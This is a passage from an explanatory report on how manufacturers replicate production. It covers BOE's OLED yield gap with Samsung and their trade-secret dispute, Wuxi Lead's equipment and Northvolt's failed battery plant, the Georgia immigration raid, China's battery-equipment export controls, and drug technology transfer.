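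B17 ramped up production during the same price swing. Its revenue was 2.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2021, compared with 1.8 billion in all of 2020. Higher prices explain only part of that increase, so the fab must have been running well below capacity for much of 2020. TCL CSOT was fitting out t7 when prices were at their lowest and had little reason to hurry. With losses on this scale, a private company without public partners might have stopped after one fab.

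### The fabs in 2026

Sharp's Sakai fab ended production in late August 2024, according to DIGITIMES's *10.5G panel line*. China Electronics News reported that the fab's 60-inch and 70-inch panels sold for less than the 65-inch and 75-inch panels from Gen 10.5 fabs, sizes that had become standard. Lower costs in China also hurt the fab. Sharp had built it quickly and was years ahead of its rivals, but they copied the idea with slightly larger glass, leaving Sharp with nonstandard panel sizes.

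The Chinese fabs now dominate the market. *China's 10.5 generation panel depreciation to boost TV panel market dominance*, by Kuo and Chen, cites a forecast that BOE and TCL CSOT would control over 72 percent of the LCD television panel market by 2026. The fabs' reported costs are also falling as the two companies finish writing off the cost of the machines. BOE's depreciation came to about 38 billion yuan in 2024, according to its *投资者关系活动记录表* (2025), a record of a meeting with investors.

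Counterpoint Research put the utilisation of Chinese display fabs at around 85 percent for six quarters in a row, and regarded a dip to about 82 percent in the third quarter of 2026 as a deliberate move to steady prices. BOE, TCL CSOT and Sharp have also cut production at their Gen 10.5 fabs for five to seven days over China's October holiday, according to DQIndia's *LCD TV panel makers plan to cut utilization rates to stabilize operations*. The Sharp fab is presumably the one in Guangzhou. Kuo (2026) reported in *China's LCD trio flexes newfound pricing power as Taiwan panel makers retreat* that in September 2026 China's three largest LCD makers sent customers written notices of price increases for the first time.

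New LCD capacity is coming mainly from Gen 8.6 fabs, which use slightly larger glass than Gen 8.5 fabs, according to TrendForce (2026). *BOE profit surges on LCD recovery and 8.6G OLED AI PC ramp* (Li, 2026) reports that BOE has also started mass production at a Gen 8.6 fab for OLED screens, whose pixels produce their own light.

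## The yield gap in flexible OLED screens

BOE reached its target yield at its second Gen 10.5 LCD fab within six months of making the first panel there. At its first plant for flexible OLED phone screens, by one account, BOE was still scrapping 70 percent of the units of an important panel a year after the plant opened. BOE had bought the most critical machines for the plant from Canon Tokki, the Japanese company that also supplied Samsung Display. Samsung had sold its first OLED phone screens in 2007, ten years before BOE's plant opened. Comparing the two companies is therefore a rough test of how much a manufacturer gains by buying the right machines.

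### From plastic film to finished screen

An OLED (organic light-emitting diode) screen has red, green and blue spots of organic material that glow when current flows through them, and more current makes them brighter. A transistor in an OLED screen has to supply its spot with a steady current for years, while one in an LCD only has to set a voltage. Small differences between OLED transistors show up as stripes or blotches, so each spot needs several transistors to even out the current. A phone screen with three million pixels, two spots per pixel (neighbouring pixels share colours) and seven transistors per spot has about 42 million transistors, more than a 4K LCD television has.

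To make a flexible panel, a fab spreads liquid polyimide, a heat-resistant plastic, on a glass sheet and bakes it into a film. It builds the screen on this film, then fires a laser through the glass to separate the film from it. Dust trapped in the plastic can break the layers above, and a badly adjusted laser can ruin the panel after most of the work is done.

The transistors come next. Laser pulses melt a film of silicon so briefly that it crystallises into low-temperature polysilicon without overheating the plastic. If the pulses are uneven, the transistors will be too. More expensive panels use LTPO (low-temperature polycrystalline oxide), which adds transistors made of a metal oxide that leaks less current. An LTPO screen can save power by refreshing less often, but the fab has more layers to deposit and align.

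Canon Tokki's machines then heat organic materials in a vacuum until they evaporate. The vapour passes through a fine metal mask, a thin sheet with millions of tiny holes, and settles on the array. If the mask sags, stretches as it warms or sits a few thousandths of a millimetre out of place, colours land in the wrong spots. The fab then seals the panel with thin films that protect it from water and oxygen. A single pinhole lets in moisture, which causes a dark spot that may appear only later.

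After testing and cutting the panels, manufacturers attach the driver chips and the cover glass. In a 2023 legal complaint against BOE, Samsung Display called attaching the glass without air gaps one of the major challenges of this final stage. The panel can also crack or peel.

Fabs can repair few of these faults. Washing off a misplaced organic layer would destroy the layers around it, and a phone maker will usually reject a screen with one visible dark dot. But phone screens are small, so each dot ruins only a small part of the sheet. Based on capacity figures in OLED-Info's *BOE Display*, one Gen 6 sheet (1,500 by 1,850 millimetres) at BOE's plant in Chengdu, called B7, holds about 167 phone screens. If fatal defects occur at random, an 80 percent yield means

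167 × −ln 0.80 ≈ 37 fatal defects per sheet

or 13 per square metre. BOE's Wuhan LCD fab had at most about 0.04 per square metre at 95 percent yield. The comparison is rough, because many OLED losses come from misalignment or cracks, but an OLED line can evidently have some 300 times as many fatal defects per square metre and still sell most of its screens.

### The published yields

Yield figures for OLED plants come mostly from analysts, the trade press and manufacturers. OLED-Info and Mertens (2019) reported estimates for BOE's B7 plant by the brokerage CLSA and the market research firm DSCC. Gizchina followed one BOE panel, and MacroPolo's *Samsung vs. BOE* compared the two companies. A repost on rtenews (2020) covered BOE's first attempt to supply Apple. CnTechPost (2021) and Panox Display's *BOE flexible OLED shipment target 100 million units* carried BOE's own claims. The latest estimate,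 for BOE's B11 plant in Mianyang, comes from UBI Research's *BOE B11 Achieves 35 Million iPhone Panel Shipments*.

| Date | Plant or product | Yield | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | BOE | As low as 10 percent | MacroPolo |
| April 2018 | BOE B7 | Over 60 percent | CLSA, in OLED-Info |
| Third quarter of 2018 | BOE 6.39-inch panel | 10 percent | Gizchina |
| Fourth quarter of 2018 | BOE 6.39-inch panel | 30 percent | Gizchina |
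| March 2019 | BOE B7 | Over 75 percent (CLSA) or about 50 percent (DSCC) | Mertens |
| 2019 | BOE | 50 to 70 percent | MacroPolo |
| 2019 | Samsung | 80 percent | MacroPolo |
| June 2020 | BOE flexible panels | About 20 percent | rtenews |
| March 2021 | BOE "mature products" | Above 80 percent | BOE, in CnTechPost |
| About 2022 | BOE flexible panels | Over 80 percent | BOE, in Panox Display |
| About 2025 | BOE B11 | About 89 percent | UBI Research |

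Each of these figures is a single number for a product, plant or company, with no breakdown into the array, panel and module stages. The breakdown matters because the owner of a line that passes 90 percent at each stage can truthfully report either 90 percent for one stage or 73 percent for all three.

CLSA's early yield figures are hard to reconcile with BOE's screen sales. According to OLED-Info's *BOE officially starts to produce flexible 5.5" smartphone OLED panels*, B7 could process 16,000 sheets a month by late 2017. At 167 screens per sheet, that is 32 million screens a year, or 19 million at 60 percent yield. CLSA had forecast shipments of 19 million for 2018, but BOE shipped only 2.7 million flexible panels to Huawei, its main customer. Weak orders could explain some of the shortfall, and Huawei's panels were larger. Even so, the shipments fit Gizchina's yield figure of 10 to 30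 percent much better. CLSA may have been counting simpler panels or fewer production stages.

Gizchina put the cost of a 6.39-inch panel in late 2018 at $80 for BOE and $60 for Samsung, a smaller gap than their yields would suggest. If Samsung's yield was already 80 percent, BOE's lower yield alone could have made its panels up to 2.7 times as expensive as Samsung's. Part of the reason is that makers add chips and cover glass only to panels that have passed earlier tests, so those costs don't rise with scrap. Public subsidies probably explain much of the rest. OLED-Info reported that DSCC expected subsidies for BOE's fabs to make its panels cheaper than Samsung's by the end of 2019.

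The apparent collapse in BOE's yield in 2020 probably arises because the 20 percent figure refers to a different product or plant. rtenews was writing about panels for Apple and dated the start of volume production to 2019, two years after B7 opened.

There is less evidence about yields at the other plants. MacroPolo's 80 percent figure is for Samsung as a whole, not for A3, Samsung's main Gen 6 plant. BOE made its claim in about 2022, before its third plant, B12 in Chongqing, was due to start production. Much less is publicly known about yields at TCL CSOT and Visionox, two other Chinese OLED makers, than at BOE.

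### Apple as a check on quality

Apple buys phone screens from Samsung, LG Display and BOE and tests them before approving them, so its decisions are a useful check on BOE's claims. However, a panel can pass all of its maker's tests and still fail Apple's.

BOE missed the order for the 2020 iPhones, and LG planned to make more panels to cover the shortfall. According to The Elec, Apple gave BOE conditional approval for the iPhone 13 in September 2021, with production at its B11 plant. BOE had claimed yields above 80 percent six months earlier. Apple's approval makes a large improvement believable, though it doesn't confirm the exact number.

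Samsung's complaint cites a 9to5Mac report from July 2022 that Apple had cleared BOE to make iPhone 14 screens after a "cheating incident". BOE had reportedly changed the circuit width in its iPhone 13 panels without telling Apple. Wider circuits are easier to make without breaks, so BOE may have departed from Apple's design to raise its yield.

BOE shipped 35 million standard iPhone panels in 2025, all from B11, according to OLED-Info's *BOE AMOLED shipments to Apple are increasing*. UBI Research's *BOE Secures Annual Production Capacity of 100 Million iPhone OLED Panels* estimates that B11 could make about 100 million a year at 90 percent utilisation and 85 percent yield. At the plant's reported 73 percent utilisation and 89 percent yield, it would make about 85 million. Apple apparently took less than half of B11's output, so the 89 percent yield may partly reflect panels for less demanding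 customers.

LTPO has been much harder for BOE. Wccftech's *China’s BOE Fails To Meet Apple’s Exacting Standards For The iPhone 17*, citing ZDNet Korea, reports that BOE could not supply 10 million LTPO panels for the iPhone 17 and that the order went to Samsung. UBI Research saw signs that BOE's supply was extending to the iPhone 17 Pro. But in June, 김 (2026) reported in *삼성D·LGD, 애플 OLED 양산 돌입…전량 韓 디스플레이 탑재* that BOE had failed to win a place in that autumn's new Apple products. Chen (2026) reported in *Apple clears Samsung Display and LG Display OLED modules for iPhone 18* that Samsung and LG had received final approval for the iPhone 18 Pro models.

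By September, BOE's share of Apple's OLED supply had fallen to 14 percent. Jin (2026), in *Китайские экраны для iPhone оказались недостаточно качественными*, named LTPO quality as the main reason. The Elec reported that Samsung's capacity fell from 165,000 sheets a month in 2019 as it too introduced LTPO, along with other new methods.

### Masks, parts and experience

At first, BOE could not get the best masks for its Canon Tokki machines. According to EqualOcean's *China's Screen Dreams*, Samsung had an exclusive contract with the Japanese mask maker DNP, which had ties to Hitachi Metals, seen as the only source of suitable metal. After the contract ran out in 2018, BOE could buy from DNP. BOE's yields rose soon afterwards, so poor masks probably held it back in its first year, but they can't explain why it failed to satisfy Apple in 2020.

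The evaporation equipment may not have been identical either, since two companies can own the same make of evaporator but use different linear sources, the parts that heat and release the organic material. Samsung's complaint cites a Korean report that BOE bought its linear sources from a Shanghai company founded by former Samsung employees. The report estimated that BOE would otherwise have been one to two years further behind.

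Experience explains more of the pattern. BOE's B7 plant took more than three years to get from its first panels to the 80 percent yield BOE claimed, a climb similar to those at new battery plants. BOE then struggled again when Apple wanted LTPO panels, which Samsung already knew how to make, so experience with one kind of panel seems to carry over only partly to a harder one.

### Samsung's trade-secret case

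In October 2023, Samsung asked the US International Trade Commission (USITC), which can block imports, to act against BOE. Samsung accused BOE of obtaining its secrets through suppliers and through engineers hired away from Samsung. Its most detailed allegations concern Toptec, a South Korean company that used Samsung's design to build laminators, machines that attach curved cover glass. Samsung had forbidden Toptec to sell these machines to anyone else.

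According to the complaint, people at Toptec set up a front company in March 2018, and BOE ordered sixteen laminators from it that July for at least $17.2 million. Eight had shipped by 21 August. South Korean courts convicted eleven Toptec executives and employees of leaking the technology to Chinese companies, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling in July 2023.

Samsung alleged that when BOE's panels cracked in tests on the laminators, the sellers told BOE how Samsung had solved a similar problem. If that is true, BOE needed Samsung's know-how even to use a machine built to Samsung's design.

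BOE's yield on the 6.39-inch panel tripled in the quarter after the first laminators shipped. The timing suggests the laminators helped, but yields often rise quickly early in a production ramp, and better masks had just become available.

In July 2025 a judge at the commission found that BOE had misappropriated secrets in four of five categories. BOE had failed to prove that it developed them independently or could have derived them from public sources, according to USITC's *Issuance of Initial Determination on Violation of Section 337* (2025). The judge recommended banning the affected imports for 14 years and 8 months. In September the commission agreed to review some legal questions and whether BOE had harmed an American industry, but it did not reopen the findings of misappropriation, according to USITC's *Notice of a Commission Determination to Review in Part* (2025).

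The commission never imposed the ban. Samsung and BOE settled in November 2025 and dropped their lawsuits worldwide, according to Counterpoint Research's *SDC, BOE Reach Settlement Following ITC’s Preliminary Ruling* (2025). ip fray's *Samsung Display, BOE informed ITC of settlement* reports that they notified the commission 44 minutes before its final ruling was due, and mentions a rumoured settlement value of $700 million to $1 billion. The commission closed the case on 5 January 2026 without taking a position on the points under review, according to USITC's *Notice of a Commission Determination to Grant a Joint Motion to Terminate* (2026). The Korea Times' *Samsung Display wins OLED patent suit over BOE* (2025) reported that a separate patent case had ended without a ban in March 2025, although the commission upheld a finding that BOE had infringed three Samsung patents.

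The length of the proposed ban is a clue to how much time the secrets might have saved. In an earlier case, the commission said it bases such bans on how long independent development would have taken, according to the law firm Finnegan. But the estimates are very uncertain. Experts in that case proposed anything from six months to twenty years, and the commission chose ten. The ban on BOE may also have included time to cancel out unfair profits, according to SamMobile (2025). Its length therefore doesn't show that BOE skipped nearly fifteen years of work, but the case does suggest that BOE did not close the gap by practice alone.

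### The Gen 8.6 lines

Samsung and BOE have since built lines that make OLED screens for laptops and tablets on much larger Gen 8.6 glass, which measures 2,290 by 2,620 millimetres. BOE broke ground on its B16 plant in Chengdu in March 2024, received the first process machines on 20 May 2025 and produced the first working panel in December 2025, according to IT之家's *京东方：2026年行业内第8.6代OLED产线陆续开始量产* (2026). Xinhua's *China's next-generation production line to bring thinner, cheaper displays to global laptops* (2026) dates the start of mass production to 17 June 2026. That was about 27 months after groundbreaking, slightly longer than BOE's large LCD fabs took, but well within the 34 months that EMEA Tribune reported BOE had originally allowed.

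Samsung was also in mass production by then, according to OLED-Info's *BOE officially starts mass producing IT AMOLED displays*. Samsung seems to have started first, since 第一财经's *京东方量产8.6代OLED终结三星独霸，开启中韩双强差异化竞争格局* (2026) described BOE's launch as the end of Samsung's dominance. But BOE is much closer behind Samsung than it was with phone screens.

These lines are a poor test of identical machines. BOE bought evaporators from South Korea's Sunic for B16, which can make both flexible and glass-based panels. Samsung's line makes glass-based panels and cost about a third as much as B16, according to UBI Research's *Progress of BOE’s 8.6-Generation OLED Line (B16) for IT Applications*.

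BOE's launch announcement, carried by 中华网's *BOE（京东方）中国首条第8.6代AMOLED生产线量产 开启全球高端显示新篇章* (2026), claims an advantage in yield but gives no number. Larger screens make a high yield harder to reach. A 14-inch laptop screen, B16's first product, takes up about 3.4 times as much of the sheet as the phone screens in the B7 calculation. If B16 had as many fatal defects per square metre as a phone line with an 89 percent yield, its own yield would be

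0.89^3.4 ≈ 0.67

or about two-thirds. Laptop screens have coarser pixels, which should help, but BOE also chose LTPO for B16, the technology it has struggled to make to Apple's standard.

The gap has closed for some panels but not others. BOE's reported yield at B11 is higher than the one MacroPolo gave for Samsung in 2019, though Samsung has probably improved since then. BOE also shipped more than 80 million flexible panels in the first half of 2026, according to OLED-Info's *BOE shipped over 80 million flexible OLED displays*. But it is still clearly behind on the LTPO panels for Apple's most expensive phones.

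BOE has begun making 11-inch OLED panels for the iPad Air before receiving Apple's final approval, and hopes to ship them in January 2027, according to Levytam (2026), in *BOE Starts Making OLED iPad Air Panels Ahead of Apple Approval*.

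## Equipment suppliers as carriers of know-how

Equipment suppliers build solutions to earlier customers' problems into their machines, so a new buyer gets part of the manufacturing process with the machine, but not all of it. BOE, for example, bought evaporators from Samsung's supplier, Canon Tokki, and still took years to make good OLED screens.

### What comes with a machine

Equipment suppliers can most easily hand over the recipe, a list of machine settings such as speed, temperature and tension. The supplier works out a starting recipe, and the buyer adjusts it to its own materials.

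The machine then has to pass two tests. In the factory acceptance test, the buyer's engineers visit the supplier's factory and check the machine against figures in the contract, such as its speed and the share of good parts it makes. This test catches faults while the machine's designers are still nearby, as LG's trials in South Korea did for its Polish lines. The supplier then ships the machine, reassembles it and repeats the checks in a site acceptance test, using the buyer's power, air, materials and operators.

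Installation crews bring knowledge that the manuals leave out. A technician who has started up the same machine in ten factories may recognise a fault from the way the foil wrinkles, and operators working alongside can learn some of this. A service contract keeps these technicians available after the handover.

Suppliers also carry lessons from one customer to the next. Wuxi Lead Intelligent Equipment, a Chinese company that makes machines for nearly every step of battery production, describes how it does this in its *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*. Its engineers inspect a customer's factory before designing anything. Once a prototype works, they record the problems and fixes for use in later projects. A newcomer can therefore benefit from problems already solved on its competitors' projects. Customers try to limit this, as Samsung did when it forbade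 Toptec to sell its laminators to anyone else.

### Tools, lines and turnkey factories

A manufacturer that buys tools individually can pick the best machine for each step, but it has to make them work together. In an integrated line, one supplier connects a series of machines with conveyors and software and is responsible for the result. In a turnkey factory, the supplier designs and equips the whole plant and hands it over ready to run. Even then, the buyer normally provides the product design, materials and workforce.

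Connecting the machines is hard because the line can fail even when each machine passes its own test. A winding machine might run perfectly on good foil, then jam on foil whose edges the cutter has left slightly wavy. If the two machines come from different companies, each company can show that its machine meets the contract. A line built from six suppliers' machines in sequence has five boundaries where this can happen. Buying every machine from one supplier removes those boundaries, but the buyer then has to accept that supplier's weakest machine along with its best.

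Sellers use "turnkey" loosely. According to TheElec, Wuxi Lead supplied the Swedish battery maker Northvolt with a turnkey equipment package, but it covered cell assembly and formation (the first charge), not the whole plant.

### Wuxi Lead

Wuxi Lead has been a core supplier to CATL since 2014, according to The Bamboo Works, and its other customers include Tesla, BMW, Volkswagen, Toyota, LG and SK. The research firm Frost & Sullivan put Wuxi Lead's share of the world market for lithium battery equipment at 15.5 percent, according to The Standard's *Wuxi Lead opens Hong Kong IPO at nearly 27pc discount*.

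Lead Intelligent can supply a complete battery line, from slurry mixing to cell testing, along with the vehicles that move materials and the software that schedules the work. It says one line can make up to 6 GWh of large cells a year, so a plant the size of CATL's first phase at Debrecen would need about six. But many customers buy less than a full line. The Italian company FAAM, for example, ordered only the end-of-line equipment for an 8 GWh plant, according to Lead Intelligent's announcement.

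Wuxi Lead describes the time between delivery and the customer's acceptance as "relatively long" without giving a number, but its accounts allow an estimate. It keeps delivered machines on its books as stock until the customer accepts them. In 2025 that stock averaged 9.8 billion yuan, and the cost of everything it sold during the year was 9.95 billion yuan, so

average wait for acceptance ≈ 9.8 / 9.95 ≈ 1 year

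The same method gives at least five months for making the machines, which brings the total to about a year and a half. The average also covers solar and other equipment, though batteries account for two-thirds of the revenue. It includes customers who were slow because they hadn't finished their building or had run out of money, so a well-prepared buyer should wait less. Still, a year is a large part of the time it takes to build a battery plant.

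Wuxi Lead is trying to shorten the wait by shipping some equipment already assembled. It claims that this makes installing and commissioning one of its systems for charging new cells 30 percent more efficient. If that means 30 percent more work gets done in the same time, a twelve-month job would take a little over nine months.

Customers usually hold back 10 percent of the price for a year after accepting the equipment, which gives Wuxi Lead a reason to keep fixing faults. The company receives this last payment if the equipment has no quality problems, which is a weaker requirement than a good yield of the buyer's cells. Wuxi Lead advertises a yield above 99 percent for its grid-storage battery lines. That is far above the average in Fraunhofer's data even for a five-year-old plant, so the claim presumably describes experienced customers making an established product, or covers only some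 of the production steps.

### Northvolt's plan and its output

Northvolt had the money to buy good equipment but had never made batteries at scale. Former Tesla executives founded its predecessor in 2015. Northvolt later raised more than $15 billion, won orders worth $50 billion and announced six large factories in Europe and North America, according to Liang and Hu, two journalists at a Chinese state newspaper. The first of these was at Skellefteå in northern Sweden, with an initial capacity of 16 GWh a year, according to ABB, which supplied its power equipment. Northvolt wanted 150 GWh across all its plants by 2030.

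Northvolt chose Wuxi Lead as a key supplier in 2018, according to a Brussels Signal (2026) article about a new book on the company. It also bought from several South Korean firms and worked with Marubeni of Japan. An early industry estimate in TheElec put the Wuxi Lead order at about 100 billion won (roughly $80 million).

The factory hardly produced anything. From January to September 2023 it delivered 79.8 megawatt-hours, according to Liang and Hu (2026), in *Absurdity! Blaming Northvolt's Collapse on China*. That is enough for about 1,300 cars with 60-kilowatt-hour batteries. As a share of nameplate capacity, the annual rate was

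(79.8 × 12/9) / 16,000 ≈ 0.7 percent

Hausmann (2025) cites a Financial Times investigation that also put output below 1 percent of capacity. In the same period, Northvolt was losing more than $100 million a month, which exceeded the estimated price of the Wuxi Lead order. A supplier penalty of a tenth of the price for bad equipment would cover very little of such a loss.

Customers then began to leave. BMW cancelled an order worth about €2 billion in June 2024, and the truck maker Scania looked for other suppliers. In September Northvolt cut 1,600 jobs, a quarter of its staff, and suspended the expansion at Skellefteå. Fortune (2025) reported that the company hoped to make just over 1 GWh in 2025, about 6 percent of capacity. Northvolt filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States in November 2024 and for bankruptcy in Sweden on 12 March 2025.

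### Why the equipment was not enough

The Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter gives the explanation that most directly blames the machines. It found that Wuxi Lead's machines reached Skellefteå without factory tests because of pandemic travel restrictions, according to Evertiq's *Northvolt sank by untested machines* (2026). Technical problems then kept recurring, even with the supplier's engineers on site, and caused at least ten months of delay. TheElec's sources complained most about the formation equipment and said Northvolt planned to buy its next assembly machines from South Korean companies.

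Liang and Hu reject this account, arguing that the same supplier's machines run well for CATL, Tesla and others, and that all its exports to the European Union have passed independent certification. Neither point settles the matter. CATL knows how to make cells and can correct a machine that arrives badly adjusted. European certification mainly concerns safety, so a certified machine can still make bad cells.

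However, the ten-month delay cannot explain most of the shortfall. With that delay alone, Northvolt should have been approaching its 2024 target of 16 GWh by late 2025, but it was hoping for only 1 GWh.

Hausmann puts more weight on the difficulty of combining equipment from suppliers that each led their own field. Because Northvolt bought from several of them, it was responsible for connecting the machines, which requires experience of running a cell factory. Liang and Hu cite a report that none of Northvolt's senior executives had built a cell factory before. According to the book that Brussels Signal describes, Northvolt's leaders largely ignored a warning about how many senior hires lacked experience of large-scale battery production.

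Northvolt did have many experienced outside workers on site. Its supplier Wuxi Lead sent hundreds, according to KrASIA's *Northvolt's fall*. In an article reposted by World Energy Data, a construction worker said that Chinese and Korean crews lived in a separate camp and came in every day "to install and run the machines". They stayed longer than planned. A former engineer recalled that when Swedish staff didn't hear an alarm, someone from Wuxi Lead used Google Translate to tell them to leave the building.

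CATL also sent hundreds of Chinese workers to Thuringia, and that plant worked, probably mainly because they had already made the same cells on the same kind of line. The visitors at Northvolt knew their machines, but nobody had mass-produced Northvolt's cells before, so no one could tell the operators what good production looked like. Liang and Hu cite insiders who said that up to 80 percent of the products failed quality standards, mainly because the process was badly designed, which a machine supplier can do little to fix.

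Making battery cells is also too complicated to learn quickly. Oskar Larsson of Chalmers University of Technology studied the start-up of a Swedish lithium-ion battery factory from 2022 to 2025. Evertiq's *Europas batterikamp avgörs inte i labbet* (2026) reports that Larsson's thesis counts more than 600 process variables and about 2,000 relationships between them that affect the quality of a cell. A supplier can give the buyer good starting values for the variables on its own machines. But many of the relationships are between machines from different suppliers, or between a machine and the buyer's slurry, and the buyer has to discover those by running the line.

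Northvolt made this harder by doing too much at once. It kept planning new factories while its Skellefteå factory was failing, and it tried to make its own cathode material as well as cells. KrASIA reports that some of the equipment it bought sat in warehouses and that one line stood idle for lack of materials.

Northvolt's plant improved after the company cut back. In its bankruptcy statement, Northvolt said that output from its main production lines had doubled since September 2024 and that yield had improved by 50 percent, but it gave no starting point. If only 20 percent of cells had been good at first, that improvement would have raised the yield to 30 percent. Northvolt was learning, but at that yield it would still have been far from competing with a Korean plant at 90 percent.

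### Skellefteå after the bankruptcy

Northvolt's battery factory kept making cells for Scania, its last customer, until 30 June 2025. By then the staff had shrunk from about 900 to 300 in a month, according to Evertiq's *Production stops at Northvolt's battery plant* (2025).

Lyten, an American battery company, acquired Northvolt's assets in 2026. It owns the buildings and machines but has to replace most of the people who had begun to understand them. *Lyten fortsätter shoppingrundan, nu i Norge* (Staunstrup, 2026) reported that Lyten was recruiting 600 staff in Sweden in August. *Lyten söker partner för katodtillverkning i Skellefteå* (Evertiq, 2026) reported that it was importing cathode material from Asia at the end of October and looking for a partner to make the material at Skellefteå. The imports suggest that Lyten was either making cells there or preparing to.

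Lyten is also the preferred bidder for Morrow Batteries, a Norwegian company that went bankrupt in May 2026, according to Evertiq's *Lyten selected as preferred bidder for Morrow Batteries* (2026). With Morrow, it would make three types of battery, which looks uncomfortably like Northvolt's habit of expanding early. Evertiq's *Hård kritik mot Lyten* (2026) reported that Morrow's founder, Frederic Hauge, has criticised Lyten's technology, customer contracts and financing.

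### The raid in Georgia

Northvolt lacked a proven process, despite its visiting specialists. On 4 September 2025, an experienced manufacturer with a proven process lost its visiting specialists when US immigration agents detained 475 people at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building near Savannah, Georgia. It was the largest single-site operation in the history of the Homeland Security Department's investigative arm, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Detains 475 in Migrant Raid at Georgia EV Battery Plant* (2025), and followed a months-long inquiry into employment practices.

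After a week in detention, 316 South Koreans flew home with 14 other people from Asian countries, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported. Most of the workers at the centre of the raid worked for LG's suppliers, according to Claims Journal (2025). It is unclear how many were installing or adjusting machines rather than doing ordinary construction work.

At the time of the immigration raid, the $4.3 billion battery plant looked ready to run from outside and was due to open later that year. A week later, Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, said the raid would delay the plant by at least two to three months. He said companies would have to fill the empty posts and "for the most part, those people are not in the U.S.", according to Transport Topics' *Hyundai Says Battery Plant Delayed After Immigration Raid*.

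Muñoz's remark is the best evidence that the plant depended on specialists, since local firms could have replaced ordinary builders. LG had already opened two American cell plants with General Motors, yet most of the people it needed were still abroad. The length of the delay is weaker evidence, because it was a forecast and included any time lost to the raid itself and to the departure of other workers. Still, the delay shows that a lack of specialists can hold up a copied plant even when the building is nearly finished and most of the money has been spent.

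Hyundai planned to get batteries from other plants in the meantime, including its joint venture with SK On in Georgia, which was not yet running either. By mid-September, the US and South Korea were discussing a visa programme for specialists at large battery plants, according to Accardi's *Delays Hit Hyundai's Battery Plant After U.S. Immigration Raid*.

### China's export controls

A month after the raid, China threatened to restrict the machines as well. On 9 October 2025 it announced that exporters would need a licence for several kinds of battery equipment from 8 November. SMM's *China Suspends Lithium Battery and Material Export Controls for One Year* quotes the text, which lists machines for winding, stacking, hot pressing, filling with electrolyte, formation and measuring capacity. These are the assembly and finishing steps that Wuxi Lead equipped at Northvolt. The list of cell-making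 equipment omits mixers and coating machines, although mixing and coating are among the riskiest steps in ramping up production.

The controls on know-how were narrower. They covered technology for making cells that store at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram, more than most car batteries do. A Chinese engineer could apparently still explain how to make an ordinary cell, but exporting the machines to make it would require a licence.

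China's commerce ministry would have decided each application at its discretion. Applicants typically have to provide details of their sales, staff and main customers, along with a certificate stating how the buyer will use the goods, according to Benchmark's *China extends export controls to lithium ion batteries and battery materials*. After China announced controls on graphite in 2023, exports jumped before the rules took effect. Machines are harder to stockpile than graphite, because buyers who order them early still need a building to put them in and a crew to start them.

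China suspended the new rules on 7 November 2025, a day before they were due to take effect, as part of a trade truce with the United States. The suspension was to last until 10 November 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2025), so exporters needed no licence under these rules for most of 2026. But a complete line takes at least five months to make, by the estimate above, so one ordered after early June might not be ready before the suspension ended.

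### When many customers order at once

Even with free trade and easy visas, a supplier can start only so many lines at a time. If each crew handles one line, then

lines started up per year = number of crews / years per line

Suppose a supplier has 20 crews and each takes a year to start up a line. If customers order 40 lines, half of the lines wait a year for a crew. The supplier could split every crew in two and add new recruits to each half. But if these less experienced crews need 18 months per line, 40 of them finish about 27 lines a year, so doubling the number of crews raises output by only a third at first. Difficult customers also make the queue longer, because a crew that stays ten extra months at one factory, as may have happened at Northvolt, completes little more than half as many lines in that time.

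Starting up machines seems to limit Wuxi Lead more than building them does. In the company's 2025 accounts, the value of unfinished machines in its own workshops fell by 10 percent over the year, while the value of delivered machines awaiting acceptance rose by 18 percent. Some of that rise may reflect a burst of deliveries late in the year. The company also seems to have had spare staff after a weak 2024, because revenue grew by 22 percent in 2025 while staff costs fell slightly. A sharper rise in orders would put more strain on the company.

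One unnamed customer provided 21 percent of Wuxi Lead's revenue in 2025, according to its accounts. If Wuxi Lead had too few crews for its orders, it would have good reason to serve such a customer first. Newcomers would probably wait longest for crews, and they would also need them for longer.

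## Moving an approved drug process to another site

A battery plant can start selling cells once its customers accept them. A drug plant also needs approval from a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Regulators approve the manufacturing process and the site as well as the drug, so a company that wants to make an approved drug at a second site must prove that the process there is equivalent to the original.

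### Why regulators approve the factory

Testing finished medicines can't catch every fault, partly because many tests destroy the sample. Suppose one vial in every thousand contains bacteria, and the company tests 20 vials from the batch. Its chance of finding a bad one is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2 percent

The company therefore has to keep the bacteria out. Good manufacturing practice (GMP), the set of rules for doing this, covers clean rooms, staff training, equipment maintenance and written records of every batch. Government inspectors visit factories to check that companies follow the rules. BioNTech (2021), a release from the German company that developed a COVID-19 vaccine with Pfizer, describes GMP as a way to reduce risks that testing the final product cannot eliminate.

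The process matters most for biological drugs. A laboratory can confirm that two factories make the same molecule when it is as simple as aspirin. Vaccines and antibodies are far larger and are often mixtures of slightly different molecules. The mixture can change with the temperature or the nutrients the cells receive, and a laboratory may miss a change that matters to patients.

Two guidelines from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards, apply when a company moves an approved process to another site. ICH Q10, from 2008, describes the quality system a drug company should run, including during a technology transfer. ICH Q5E, from 2004, covers changes in how companies make biological drugs. The versions made before and after a change must be highly similar, though they need not be identical. The company must also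 know enough to be confident that any differences won't make the drug less safe or effective.

Moving a drug process is less strict than Copy Exactly in that the new site may use different equipment, but the company has to satisfy an outside regulator. If laboratory tests leave doubts, the regulator can ask for studies in animals or people, which may take longer than the rest of the transfer.

### The steps of a transfer

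The World Health Organization's guideline on technology transfer (WHO 2022) divides the work between a sending site and a receiving site. The sending site hands over the process description, the test methods and its experience of what goes wrong, and helps with training. The receiving site provides the building, machines and staff, and has to show that it can run the process.

The two sites first do a gap analysis, comparing what the process needs with what the receiving site has. They might find that the receiving site has a smaller reactor or a different make of filter. They then do a risk analysis, ranking the gaps by how likely each one is to harm the product and how easily tests would reveal the harm.

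Test methods usually move before the process. Otherwise, when a batch fails, nobody knows whether the batch is bad or the new laboratory tested it incorrectly. Both laboratories test samples from the same batches, and their results must agree within a margin chosen beforehand. Suppose the margin is 1 percentage point of purity and the new laboratory reads 0.2 points lower on average. If the uncertainty is ±0.5 points, the true difference lies between −0.7 and +0.3 points, and the method passes. With fewer samples, the uncertainty might be ±1.3 points, and the same average would fail because the true difference could be as large as 1.5 points.

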